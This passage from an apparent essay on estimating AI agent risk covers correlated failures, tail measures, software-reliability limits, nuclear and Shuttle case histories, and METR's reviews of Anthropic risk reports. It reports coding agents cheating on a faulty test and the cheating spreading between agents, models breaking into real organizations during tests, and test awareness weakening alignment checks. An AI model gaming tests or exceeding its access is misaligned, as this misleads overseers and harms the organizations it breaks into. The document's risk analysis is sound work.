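If the correlation ρ between log probability and log damage is 0.5, the variance of log expected loss is 6.31, and the mean expected loss rises from $821 to about $2,350 per deployment. The median stays at $100. If ρ is −0.5, for example because the firm watches its riskiest deployments most closely, the mean falls to $287. If the firm knew nothing about how probability and damage are related, the mean could be anywhere from about $100 to $6,700.

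Nagaraj and Lee give an example of how such a correlation arises. In their simulation of a customer-service agent, an attack affects 3% of sessions. During an attack, the agent is more likely to take harmful actions, the firm is less able to reverse them, and each action has wider effects. Multiplying the factors' averages gives an expected financial loss of $838 per session, but simulating them together gives $1,775. Attacks account for 98% of the worst 1% of sessions. The doubling depends on made-up inputs, but one attack could plausibly change all three factors in a real system too.

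A firm may be able to remove some of the correlation by splitting the harm mode. For example, it could make one estimate of probability and damage for deployments with access to customer data and another for the rest, then add up the results.

### Agents that fail together

Suppose a firm runs 100 coding agents on the same model, making 24,000 deployments a year. Even if the agents never interact, they share a failure rate that the firm doesn't know. Under the firm's probability distribution for that rate, the expected number of breaches is 6.4 a year. Because the rate may be low or high, there is a 22% chance of no breaches in a year and about a 5% chance of 24 or more.

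It is easy to make the mistake of drawing a new rate for every deployment when building the simulation in a spreadsheet. The simulation would still average 6.4 breaches a year, so the average wouldn't reveal the mistake. But the high and low rates would cancel out within each year, leaving a 0.2% chance of no breaches and less than a one-in-ten-million chance of 24 or more.

Agents can also influence one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this with programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer. Correct code failed that test, and the instructions forbade writing code just to pass it. In most of the experiments, the agents ran on an OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. When working alone, 7% of them cheated, compared with 94% of those that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted in a shared record. When an AI reviewer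 rejected nearly all of the cheats, 34% of the agents that then saw one in the record still cheated.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent could see the code of six neighbors, and planted one cheater in each. When the honest agents stayed silent, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. When they posted warnings about the faulty test, the share reached only 12%. The cheating rate was 44% among agents with at least one cheating neighbor and 2% among the rest.

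This is good evidence that one agent's misconduct can change what others do, because Vaid varied what the agents saw and kept everything else the same. It is weaker evidence about severe failures, because cheating on a faulty test is much less serious than deploying malicious code, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. The effect also depends on the model, since Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test every time it saw an accepted cheat. When the networks moved to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

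Real incidents are harder to interpret. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a case in which bad behavior seems to have spread among agents that used a shared message board. But agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were looking for ways to cheat, so they may have failed together partly because they already had the same tendencies.

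Spreading can make a very bad year much more likely without changing the average. Fix the rate at 0.0001, so that the 100 agents average 2.4 breaches a year, and compare independent breaches with breaches that come in outbreaks of 20:

| How breaches occur | Average per year | Chance of none | Chance of ten or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 2.4 | 9% | 0.02% |
| In outbreaks of 20 | 2.4 | 89% | 11% |

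At $1 million a breach, the expected loss is $2.4 million a year in both rows. With outbreaks, most years cost less than they would if breaches were independent, but about one year in nine costs $20 million or more.

The average stays the same only if the 0.0001 already includes the breaches that spread. If the firm measured it on agents working alone, and each breach then led to 19 more, the average would be 48 breaches a year. Contact between agents also made cheating more common overall in Vaid's networks. A firm whose agents read one another's work should therefore test them in groups.

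Nagaraj and Lee calculate how much money a firm would need to set aside per agent to cover its losses in 99% of cases. For 256 independent agents, the amount is $153 each. If the agents share a model, it is $782, about five times as much, although the expected loss is $59 per agent either way.

### Counting the same loss twice

Expected damages can be added across harm modes only if each loss is counted once. Suppose the firm lists malicious code (probability 0.0001, damage $1,000,000) and leaks of customer data (probability 0.0002, damage $500,000). Each adds $100 of expected damage per deployment, for a total of $200. But if malicious code causes half of the leaks, and the $1,000,000 already includes the cost of a leak, the second entry should cover only the other half of the leaks. It then adds $50, for a total of $150.

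The overlap arises because one row describes a cause and the other a consequence. The firm can avoid it by listing only causes, or by using a rule that assigns each incident to a single row. Simulation doesn't remove the overlap, because it adds up whatever rows the assessor provides.

Double counting can also make a risk look too small. If detection stops half of all attacks and an assessor counts this in two steps, the calculated chance of success is a quarter instead of a half. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), which applies SaferAI's method to nine scenarios, sometimes leaves out the step in which attackers evade defenses, because the success rates of the other steps already reflect it.

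### Measuring the bad years

Two common measures describe losses in the worst years, which an average does not show. Value at risk at 99% is the loss that a firm exceeds in only 1% of years. Expected shortfall at 99% is the average loss in the worst 1% of years.

Value at risk can leave out a rare failure entirely. At a known rate of 0.0001, the coding agent has a 2.4% chance of a breach in a year, so its value at risk at 95% is zero whether a breach costs $1 million or $1 billion. Its expected shortfall at 95% is $480,000 for a $1 million breach and $480 million for a $1 billion breach.

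Even when value at risk isn't zero, it doesn't measure how bad the worst cases are. If the damage varies by chance with a median of $1 million and a σ of 1.5, value at risk at 99% is about $1.4 million, while expected shortfall is about $6.7 million. In Nagaraj and Lee's simulation, the two are about $17,000 and $166,000 per session. More review and better ways to reverse mistakes brought value at risk below their $2,500 limit, but expected shortfall stayed above it because those controls made irreversible transfers rarer without making them smaller.

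Value at risk for a group of agents can also exceed the sum of the agents' individual figures. One coding agent has a value at risk of zero at 95%, but three independent ones have a 7% chance of at least one breach, so their combined value at risk is $1 million. A firm that set limits for each agent separately could approve all three without noticing the combined risk. Expected shortfall avoids this problem because a group's figure is never more than the sum of its members' figures.

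Expected shortfall is harder to estimate, though, because it depends on the most extreme losses, where data is scarcest. If damage follows a Pareto distribution with a tail index below 1 and no upper limit, expected shortfall is infinite, like the mean.

### The chance that the analysis is wrong

All of these figures assume that the analysis behind them is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated probability is really the probability of the event *if* the argument for it is correct. Writing X for the event and A for the argument being sound, the probability that matters is

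P(X) = P(X if A) × P(A) + P(X if not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a developer argues that its coding agent deploys malicious code only once in a million deployments (0.000001). The firm thinks there is a 1% chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and that the rate would then be 0.001. The result is

0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.000011

This estimate is 11 times the developer's figure, and about 91% of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. Allowing for a flaw raises the lowest claims the most, proportionally. If the developer claimed one in a billion, the estimate would still be about 0.00001, but a claim of 0.0001 would rise only to 0.000109.

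A 1% chance of a serious flaw isn't especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all papers were scrutinized as closely as those in top journals. One check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* found errors in about 11% of statistical results, though most were slips in rounding or copying. A model can also be wrong even when its arithmetic is right. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had neglected the contribution of one form of lithium. The Delegation Risk Framework's worked example also has an omission, since its total no longer includes $1,000 of buggy code after Gooen adds a verifier.

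Ord and colleagues apply the argument to particle colliders, which some people feared could destroy the Earth. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano, who helped write a safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider, spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, but nobody can be that sure of an argument. An earlier collider, at Brookhaven in the United States, had run for five years before two researchers noticed a gap in its safety case. The original analysis relied partly on the Earth having survived natural collisions, but nobody would be around to observe a planet that had been destroyed. The corrected estimate was lower than the original, so a flawed argument doesn't always mean a higher risk.

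When a claimed probability is as small as one in a million, allowing for error raises the average, even though the claim could be too high or too low. The true probability can be lower by at most one in a million, but it can be higher by much more. With a claim of 30%, errors in the two directions could offset each other.

The complaint that the two added numbers are guesses is harder to answer. Ord and colleagues accept that probably nobody has accurate values for them, but argue that crude ones are enough to show when a claim is too confident. In their main example, their method raises a claimed probability of one in a billion to about one in a million. They also apply the argument to themselves. A reader who thinks Ord and colleagues are 90% likely to be wrong should still estimate about one in ten million, 100 times the original claim.

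This supports the warning more than it supports any particular replacement figure. With a 0.1% chance that the developer's argument is flawed and a failure rate of 0.0001 if it is, the developer's figure rises only to 0.0000011. With a 10% chance and a rate of 0.01, it rises to 0.001. The firm can at least base its guess about the failure rate on evidence that doesn't depend on the developer's argument. If the argument relies on the design of the agent's safeguards, for example, the firm can ask what rate it would estimate from the test record alone.

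A second argument helps if it is independent of the first. If each argument has a 1% chance of being flawed, and the failure rate is 0.001 only when both are flawed, the correction shrinks from 0.00001 to 0.0000001. But if both arguments assume that the agent behaves the same in tests as in production, they would both be flawed if that assumption were false.

### Intervals and probability boxes

Some analysts would rather not put a single distribution on something they know little about. Suppose the firm will say only that the probability is between 0.00001 and 0.001 and the damage is between $100,000 and $10 million. The expected loss is then between $1 and $10,000 per deployment.

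To run a simulation, the firm would have to choose a shape for each distribution, and the mean depends heavily on that choice. The mean is about $2,550 if the firm treats all values in each range as equally likely, and about $460 if it treats them as equally likely on a logarithmic scale. The firm has no evidence that favors either shape. Ferson (1996), in *What Monte Carlo Methods Cannot Do*, argues that an analyst who knows only the ranges should report only a range.

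Ferson makes a similar point about dependence, using an example in which an analyst knows the distributions of two quantities exactly and wants to know the probability that their product exceeds a threshold. The probability is 6.5% if the quantities are independent, but it can be anywhere from zero to 25% if the analyst doesn't know how they are related. Simulating every possible correlation doesn't reveal the whole range, because quantities can be related in ways that a correlation doesn't capture.

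A probability box gives a lowest and a highest probability of exceeding each possible loss, which makes it more specific than a plain interval but less specific than a single distribution. Suppose the firm accepts the lognormal shapes and their σs but can only place the median probability between 0.00003 and 0.0003. The chance that the expected loss exceeds $1,000 per deployment is then between 4% and 28%. Assuming a median of exactly 0.0001 would give 13%, which looks more precise than the firm's knowledge justifies.

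Iskandar (2026), in *Probability Bound Analysis for Dependence Uncertainty in Risk and Decision Models*, works through a case with a similar structure. An inspector decides how many imported animals to test for a disease that each animal has with a probability between 0.0002 and 0.0032, and an outbreak would cost between 5 and 20 million. With a precise distribution for each input, the median expected loss is about 1.4 million. With probability boxes for the infection rate and the cost, it is between 0.3 and 2.9 million. Iskandar stresses that assuming independence needs justification, but in this example the dependence assumption affected the result less than the inputs did. Across 11 sets of assumptions about dependence, the upper bound on the median ranged only from 2.86 to 3.08 million.

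The method's computation grows quickly with the number of uncertain inputs. Splitting each of 20 inputs into five slices produces about 95 trillion combinations, so large models require shortcuts. The resulting ranges can also be too wide to be very useful. In the inspection example, the chance of losing more than 3 million was between zero and about 48%, even with independent inputs.

Boxes and intervals still require judgment, because somebody has to choose the limits. A firm that can't defend 0.0001 as its best estimate may find it just as hard to defend 0.001 as a maximum. If the model is flawed and the true rate is 0.01, both the estimate and the maximum are too low.

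## Checking the estimate

Whether the firm settles on 0.0001 or on a range around it, it will want to know if the figure is right. The obvious check is to keep deploying and compare the prediction with what happens. Suppose the only question is whether the rate is 0.0001 or ten times higher. If the first *n* deployments contain no malicious code, the odds shift toward the lower rate by a factor of

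(1 − 0.0001)ⁿ / (1 − 0.001)ⁿ ≈ e^(0.0009 × *n*)

This factor reaches 20 after about 3,300 clean deployments. Someone who had thought the two rates equally likely would then be 95% sure that the lower one was correct. The coding agent would take almost 14 years to reach that many deployments. Distinguishing a rate of 0.00001 from 0.0001 with the same confidence would take about 33,000 clean deployments, or 139 years.

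One malicious deployment multiplies the odds of a 0.001 rate over a 0.0001 rate by ten, but each clean deployment lowers them slightly. One event in the first 1,000 deployments favors 0.001 by only about 4 to 1, and a second in the same 1,000 would raise that to about 40 to 1. One event in 2,600 favors neither rate, and one in 10,000 favors 0.0001 by about 800 to 1. A firm that has its first breach after four years can't tell whether it was unlucky or had the rate wrong.

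Larger errors in the estimate show up sooner. An agent with a rate of 0.01 would probably have a breach in its first year, though someone would still have to notice it.

### Scoring rare forecasts

Forecasting tournaments often grade people with the Brier score. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The main alternative is the logarithmic score, the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever happened. Lower is better for both. Here are the totals for four assessors after 10,000 deployments, one of them malicious:

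| Probability given to each deployment | Brier total | Logarithmic total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0000 | Infinite |
| 0.0001 | 0.9999 | 10.2 |
| 0.001 | 1.0080 | 16.9 |
| 0.01 | 1.98 | 105 |

The Brier score hardly distinguishes the first three assessors. The one who calls malicious code impossible scores only 0.0001 worse than the one with exactly the right rate, because all three give every deployment, including the malicious one, a probability at or near zero.

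The logarithmic score separates the assessors much better, and it gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to something that then happens. But the gap of 6.7 between the scores for 0.0001 and 0.001 is just the logarithm of the 800-to-1 odds above, so this score also takes thousands of deployments to separate them. If the one event had come in the first 1,000 deployments, the assessor who said 0.001 would have been ahead at that point.

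Another check is to pool many questions in a forecasting tournament. If an assessor is right to give each of 5,000 unrelated events a probability of 0.001, about five of them should happen. This would test how well the assessor judges small probabilities in general, but it would reveal little about this agent.

### The limits of testing software

Engineers faced the same problem when software began to fly airliners, where the usual goal is a failure probability between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹ for a flight of one to ten hours. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to confirm a probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour flight. The average time to failure would be about 10 billion hours, so the first failure would take an average of 1.1 million years to appear in tests of a single copy of the system.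 With 10,000 copies running at once, it would still take an average of 114 years.

They then looked at two possible shortcuts. The first is to fix bugs as they appear, fit a trend to the falling failure rate and project it forward. In one program from an earlier experiment, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, 23 fixes would be enough. But each remaining bug would be rarer than the last, so finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

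The second shortcut is to have separate teams write versions of the same program, then run them all and use the majority answer. As with backup pumps, the benefit depends on the versions failing independently. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found that they failed together much more often than independent versions would. Butler and Finelli add that nobody can confirm independence at the failure rates that matter, because that would take as much testing as the shortcut was supposed to save.

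Butler and Finelli found one exception, for systems that receive inputs slowly but that testers can run quickly. If a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing even to the 10⁻⁹ target takes only 16 days. The coding agent is also slow, deploying about once every 37 hours, so a failure probability of 0.0001 per deployment is roughly three failures per million hours, which Butler and Finelli would class as moderate reliability. If each test run takes an hour, 100 machines could complete 30,000 runs in under two weeks.

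For an agent like this, the bottleneck is deciding whether each run went well. Butler and Finelli warn that judging a program's answer often takes longer than producing it. A security engineer who spent half an hour on each of the 30,000 deployments would need more than seven working years. The firm could have another model judge the runs, but then it would need to know how often that model misses failures.

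Also in 1993, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini approached the question from the Bayesian side. They showed that someone with no strong opinion beforehand, who has watched a system run without failure for some period, should give it only about an even chance of getting through another period of the same length. More generally, after *n* clean deployments, the chance that the next *m* will also be clean is about

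*n* / (*n* + *m*)

To be 95% sure of a clean year of 240 deployments, the firm would first need 4,560 clean deployments, which would take 19 years. Littlewood and Strigini thought that other evidence, such as a careful development process or success with earlier products, could add only a little confidence. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood likewise concludes that the levels of reliability anyone can justify scientifically are "relatively modest".

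A group at City University London that included Littlewood later found a partial way around this, called conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor commits to one belief they can defend and assumes the worst about everything else. Suppose the assessor is 90% sure, before any testing, that the agent never produces malicious code. The method assigns the other 10% to whichever failure rate makes the final estimate worst. That rate is high enough to matter but low enough that the agent would still have a fair chance of passing the test. After *n* clean runs, the probability that the next deployment is malicious is then at most about 0.039/*n*. Fewer than 400 clean runs bring this bound below 0.0001, whereas the uniform prior used earlier needs about 10,000. If the assessor is only 50% sure, it takes about 2,800.

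The result therefore depends mostly on what justifies the 90% before the test. For a short program, a mathematical proof might justify it. A language model gives at least a tiny probability to almost any text, so "never" can't be literally true, though replacing it with "at most once in a million" barely changes the result. The harder problem is that nobody has a good argument for being 90% sure of even that.

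The result also depends on which belief the assessor starts with. If the assessor says only that the rate is 90% likely to be below 0.0001, no number of clean runs can raise that 90%. In the worst case, the other 10% of the probability lies just above 0.0001, and an agent with that rate would pass the test almost as often as one with a rate just below it.

### Half a century of reactors

WASH-1400, the 1975 reactor safety study, estimated about one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years. The world's power reactors have now run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, so the estimate implies about one melt. Three major accidents have melted five cores, one at Three Mile Island in 1979, one at Chernobyl in 1986 and three at Fukushima in 2011.

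How well the estimate fits the record depends partly on whether Fukushima counts as one accident or three. If the estimate was correct, the chance of three or more accidents was 8%, which is low but hardly refutes it. The chance of five or more independent melts was 0.4%. Whether to count Chernobyl is also debatable, since WASH-1400 studied two American plants and Chernobyl was a quite different Soviet design. Without it, two accidents would be unremarkable. But Three Mile Island happened when American plants had run for little more than 400 reactor-years, and at one in 20,000 the chance of a melt by then was about 2%. The estimate was probably too low by a factor of a few, though even after 50 years we can't be sure.

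The accidents show more about what the analysts left out. WASH-1400 gave little weight to fires, earthquakes and floods, while later studies often found that fire was among the largest contributors to risk. At Fukushima, an earthquake cut the outside power, and a tsunami more than twice as high as the plant was designed to withstand flooded the backup generators of several reactors at once. Analysts had mostly studied one reactor at a time, so their trees did not include accidents in which each reactor's emergency made the others harder to manage.

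In 1978 a committee led by the physicist Harold Lewis reviewed WASH-1400 for the US regulator. It found that the study had greatly understated its error bounds. The committee could not tell whether the estimated probability of a core melt was too high or too low, but it still recommended wider use of the method. The accident at Three Mile Island the next year supported that judgment, because it began with the kind of minor failure that the study had ranked highest. Analysts can rank causes without knowing their exact probabilities, since an error that changes them all by the same factor leaves the order the same.

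### The Space Shuttle

NASA's managers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at about one in 100,000 per flight. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the loss of Challenger in 1986, found that working engineers gave figures closer to one in 100. He pointed out that at the managers' rate, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

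NASA flew 135 Shuttle missions and lost two Shuttles, or one in 68 flights. If the engineers' estimate of one in 100 was right, the chance of two or more losses was 39%. If the managers' estimate of one in 100,000 was right, the chance was about one in a million. The first loss was almost enough to decide between them, because one loss in 25 flights favors the engineers' estimate by almost 800 to 1. A single event can be decisive when rival estimates differ by a factor of a thousand, but not when they differ by only a factor of ten.

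The managers could have checked their estimate against the record of earlier rockets before Challenger. Feynman noted that about one in 25 of the earlier solid-fuel rockets had failed, and thought that a mature design built with great care might get the failure rate below one in 100 but probably not to one in 1,000. A developer that claims its agent fails far less often than every similar agent with a record should likewise expect to be asked what makes this agent different.

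Near the end of the program, NASA analysts applied their latest risk model to the Shuttle's earlier flights. They put the chance of disaster at roughly one in ten for the early flights and one in 90 for the last ones. At one in ten, the chance of completing the 24 flights before the Challenger accident safely was only 8%. The analysts made these estimates in hindsight, knowing about both accidents and having built their causes into the model. Still, the estimates suggest that the early record, which had reassured NASA's managers, was mostly luck, and that one in 68 is an average of quite different risks that describes few of the actual flights.

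A more limited analysis proved more useful than any of the totals. Around 1990, Paté-Cornell and Paul Fischbeck studied the Shuttle's heat-resistant tiles. They estimated that about 15% of the tiles accounted for about 85% of the risk from tile failure, so NASA could see where to concentrate its inspections. They also drew attention to foam insulation that broke off the fuel tank and hit the tiles. In 2003, foam from the tank punched a hole in Columbia's wing, and the Shuttle broke up on its way home. The foam had hit a carbon panel on the wing's edge, which the study had not covered.

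### Checks a firm can run

A firm can't wait for enough breaches to check its estimate directly, but it can check the factors that go into it. If 100 firms like this one together catch 60 malicious changes in a year, instead of the 22 that the event tree predicts, some factor in the tree is badly wrong, even if no malicious change has reached production.

The catches are near misses, and nuclear regulators have a way to estimate an accident rate from near misses. When something goes wrong at an American plant, analysts estimate the probability that it would have led to core damage. In 2002, for example, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten almost through the reactor's steel lid, and the regulator's analysts put the chance of core damage at about 6 in 1,000. Adding up these probabilities and dividing by the total years of reactor operation gives the estimated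 rate.

For the 100 firms, the near-miss method counts every malicious change the agents write, about 24 a year, and multiplies that count by the 10% chance that the review misses one. This gives 2.4 breaches in 24,000 deployments, or 0.0001 per deployment. The estimate varies less by chance than a direct count of breaches, because the top of a 95% interval is 2.3 times the bottom for 24 events and 30 times the bottom for two. But the 10% comes from the same tree the firm is trying to check. If the review really misses 50% of malicious changes, the near-miss estimate and the original will both be too low by a factor of five.

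The method can also overestimate the rate. The first American study of this kind covered 1969 to 1979 and put the rate of severe core damage between about one in 600 and one in 200 reactor-years, at least 30 times the WASH-1400 figure. Industry reviewers thought this was much too high. American plants have since run for more than 4,000 reactor-years without another such accident, which would be very unlikely at one in 600. Either the reviewers were right or the changes made after Three Mile Island worked, and the accident record alone isn't enough to tell which. Acting on a near miss changes the rate being measured. For example, Anthropic notes that the UK AI Security Institute no longer enables internet access by default in its cyber tests, where Mythos 5 had acted against real organizations.

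People often draw the wrong lesson from near misses. Hot gas had damaged the seals in the Shuttle's boosters on several flights before Challenger, and foam had hit the Shuttle many times before Columbia. Each safe landing made the damage seem more tolerable. In experiments by Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley, people who learned of a near miss made riskier choices than people who hadn't. Similarly, a firm whose reviewers keep catching an agent's malicious code could conclude that its review works well, when it should also ask why the agent keeps writing such code.

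A rise in near misses may only mean that detection has improved, so the firm also has to measure detection by planting known cases. In tests of this kind at US airports, undercover investigators carried mock explosives or banned weapons through checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts, according to news leaked in 2015. The screeners had seemed effective partly because nobody knew what they were missing. The planted cases should include kinds the reviewers have never seen, and they shouldn't know when a test is under way.

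A second team can estimate the rate without seeing the first team's number. In the 1980s, a European Commission research center at Ispra in Italy asked teams from several countries to analyze the same backup water system at a nuclear plant. Their first answers differed by more than a factor of ten, more because of how they drew the fault trees than because of the failure data. If two teams give the coding agent rates of 0.00002 and 0.001, the firm's range should be at least that wide. Agreement between the teams is weaker evidence, because both may have relied on the same tests. The second estimate is more useful if the team uses a different method. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes combining fixed tests, monitoring during training and deployment, and adversarial auditing, which are unlikely to have all the same weaknesses. An insurer's price would be another outside opinion.

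Finally, the firm can write down what would change its mind before it sees the results. For the coding agent, the list might look like this:

| What the firm watches | What the tree predicts | Revise the estimate if the count is |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious changes caught by 100 firms in a year | 22 | Below 13 or above 31 |
| Planted changes missed, out of 100 | 10 | Below 5 or above 16 |
| Triggering situations in 2,000 old tickets | 10 | Below 4 or above 17 |
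| Malicious deployments at one firm in a year | 0.024 | One or more |

If the tree is right, each line has a 2% to 5% chance of raising a false alarm, and the chance that at least one of them will is about one in eight. The firm should add a rule for a new model, since most of the old results would not apply to it.

Without such a list, each surprise is easy to explain away. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts a complaint that Anthropic had told Congress its models' break-ins were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" in the tests and not as evidence of misaligned goals. Anthropic later walked back this explanation. It may have been sincere, and the misconfiguration was real. But a company that had said beforehand how it would treat a break-in during testing would have had less room to choose an interpretation afterward.

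### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR is the closest thing to a second team for a frontier developer's risk assessment, and has been reviewing Anthropic's since 2025. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined the claim that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage. Several more reviews followed in 2026.

The most relevant review, from October, is Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low". The reviewers' best guess was that this rating was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment"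 and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

So the rating stayed the same, even though most of the argument for it failed. This affects how long the rating will last, because a low risk that depends on limited ability can disappear with the next model, while one that comes from good safeguards might carry over.

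The review was also a fairly light check. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto or redact what they wrote. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change any conclusion during the publication process. But the two groups' estimates of "low" are not independent, because both groups read the same document.

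METR had reached a similarly mixed conclusion about Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. It agreed that the risk of a catastrophe substantially enabled by the model's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible, but it found several of the supporting claims weak. It worried that the model's awareness of being tested had weakened Anthropic's alignment assessment, and it knew of minor misbehavior that the assessment had missed. It also said it was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without major incidents or "dramatic new capability demonstrations".

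Weeks without an incident are weaker evidence of safety when a flaw would rarely cause one. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 5% chance that a model has a severe hidden flaw, and a 50% chance that such a flaw would cause a visible incident within those weeks. If no incident occurs, the reviewer's estimate should fall from 5% to about 2.6%. If the chance of a visible incident were only 2%, because the flaw needs a rare opportunity, the estimate should fall only to 4.9%. The same weeks are probably better evidence about ability than about rare bad tendencies. Thousands of users try to get as much as they can out of a new model and publicize what they find, so a surprising skill is unlikely to stay secret for long.

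It could also have appeared already without anyone noticing. In January 2026, an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into a real organization's systems during a test. Anthropic missed the incident in its first scan, and nobody knew about it until August. Before then, METR had written that it found the model's uneventful release reassuring. METR's statement was still correct, because it was about public use and the break-in happened in a test.

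METR has sometimes questioned Anthropic's conclusions as well as its reasoning. In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its claim that Opus 4.6 and less capable models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. For the models of July 2026, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk was low but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. This disagreement was more useful because it concerned a definite threshold, whereas two parties can disagree about whether a risk is "low" and both be right.

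### A wrong number or no number

The best reason to publish a number is that other people can find out if it is wrong. Feynman could restate a failure probability of one in 100,000 as one failure in 300 years of daily launches, which he could not have done if the probability had only been described as "low". In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) similarly argues that AI companies' claims about losing control of AI are too high-level and imprecise to "cleanly" verify or disprove.

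Ashmore's *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014) gives a more practical reason. Safety engineers in Britain often have to show that a risk is as low as reasonably practicable, which means that reducing it further would cost far more than it is worth. They can't easily show this without knowing how large the risk is. Ashmore finds that software's contribution to risk can be quantified in at least one meaningful case but probably not in all, so standards are unlikely to require developers to do so. A developer who does only what the standard requires may miss chances to reduce the risk.

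The opposing worry is that people will remember the number and forget the warnings. WASH-1400 gave its estimates with ranges and long discussions of method, but the public mostly heard its summary, which compared the risk from reactors with the risk from meteorites. The US regulator withdrew its endorsement of that summary in January 1979, two months before the Three Mile Island accident. A developer that has to publish an estimate will also be tempted to choose the most favorable of several defensible ones.

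NASA once acted on this worry. In the 1960s, General Electric estimated for NASA that the chance of landing astronauts on the Moon and bringing them home was below 5%. NASA's administrator feared the damage such a figure could do in public and stopped the work. The estimate was far too pessimistic, as six of the seven attempted landings succeeded. But NASA then relied mainly on qualitative methods for two decades, and avoiding numbers did not prevent false precision from doing harm. When somebody needed a probability of failure for the Shuttle, managers gave one in 100,000, with no analysis behind it that anyone could correct.

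On balance, the case for publishing the estimate is stronger, provided the developer also publishes its inputs, such as the trigger rate, the number of test runs and the reviewers' score on planted changes. A reader who doubts a total of "0.0001 per deployment" can then replace the factor that looks wrong and recalculate, rather than just accept or reject the total. Cotra argues that outside investigators should likewise publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that other scientists don't have to trust their judgment calls and can tell a careful evaluator from an overly friendly one.

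Companies have reasons to keep some of that evidence private. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Outsiders therefore can't redo the assessment. METR did publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers can see how much of the conclusion they must take on trust.

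## Deciding with an estimate that cannot be confirmed

A firm has to decide whether to use an agent long before anyone can confirm its failure rate. One way to do this is to work out the probability at which the decision would change. Suppose each deployment by the coding agent saves the firm $500 compared with having its programmers do the work, after paying for the agent, the review and any extra bugs. If a breach costs $3.1 million on average, using the agent pays as long as

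*p* × $3,100,000 < $500

The break-even probability is therefore 500/3,100,000, or about 0.00016 per deployment. (Strictly, *p* is the agent's rate minus the programmers' own, which isn't zero.)

The assumed rate of 0.0001 is below the break-even rate, so the agent looks worthwhile. But the firm's 90% range runs from 0.00001 to 0.001, with a 36% chance that the true rate is above break-even. With a mean expected loss of $821 per deployment, the agent is not worth deploying, though it would be at the $394 calculated earlier for half the uncertainty. The decision therefore depends on how wide the firm makes its range, and that width is also a guess.

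More research may not be worth the cost. If the firm could learn the true failure rate, it would use the agent only if the rate was below break-even. On average, this would be worth about $198 more per deployment than not using the agent. Over the roughly 100 deployments before the firm changes models, that comes to less than $20,000, which is not enough to pay an engineer to check 30,000 test runs.

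### Capping the damage

The firm can limit the damage more easily than it can learn the probability. If it restricts the agent's access so that malicious code can cost at most $50,000, the break-even probability rises to 500/50,000, or 1%. That is 100 times the assumed rate and ten times the top of the firm's range. Two assessors who put the rate at 0.00002 and 0.001 would disagree about whether to give the agent full access, but both would approve the restricted version. Even if the restrictions made the agent less useful and cut the saving to $200, the break-even probability would be 0.4%.

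When Gooen's code deployer uses more than half of its risk budget, the Delegation Risk Framework suggests reducing its permissions as one option but works through another, the verifier. The verifier's benefit depends on two unconfirmed numbers, the 0.0001 and the 99% catch rate, and both matter less if the deployer has fewer permissions. Anthropic's *Zero risk isn't the job*, a guide for heads of corporate security, similarly recommends making the risk from agents "legible and bounded" instead of trying to eliminate it.

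A cap can fail, though. Suppose that it fails in some share of breaches, which then cost the full $3.1 million on average:

| Share of breaches in which the cap fails | Average damage | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $50,000 | 1% |
| 1% | $80,500 | 0.6% |
| 10% | $355,000 | 0.14% |
| 50% | $1.6 million | 0.03% |

The break-even probability stays above the firm's range, which ends at 0.1%, even if the cap fails one time in ten. If the cap fails half the time, the break-even probability falls within that range, and the decision again depends on the agent's exact failure rate.

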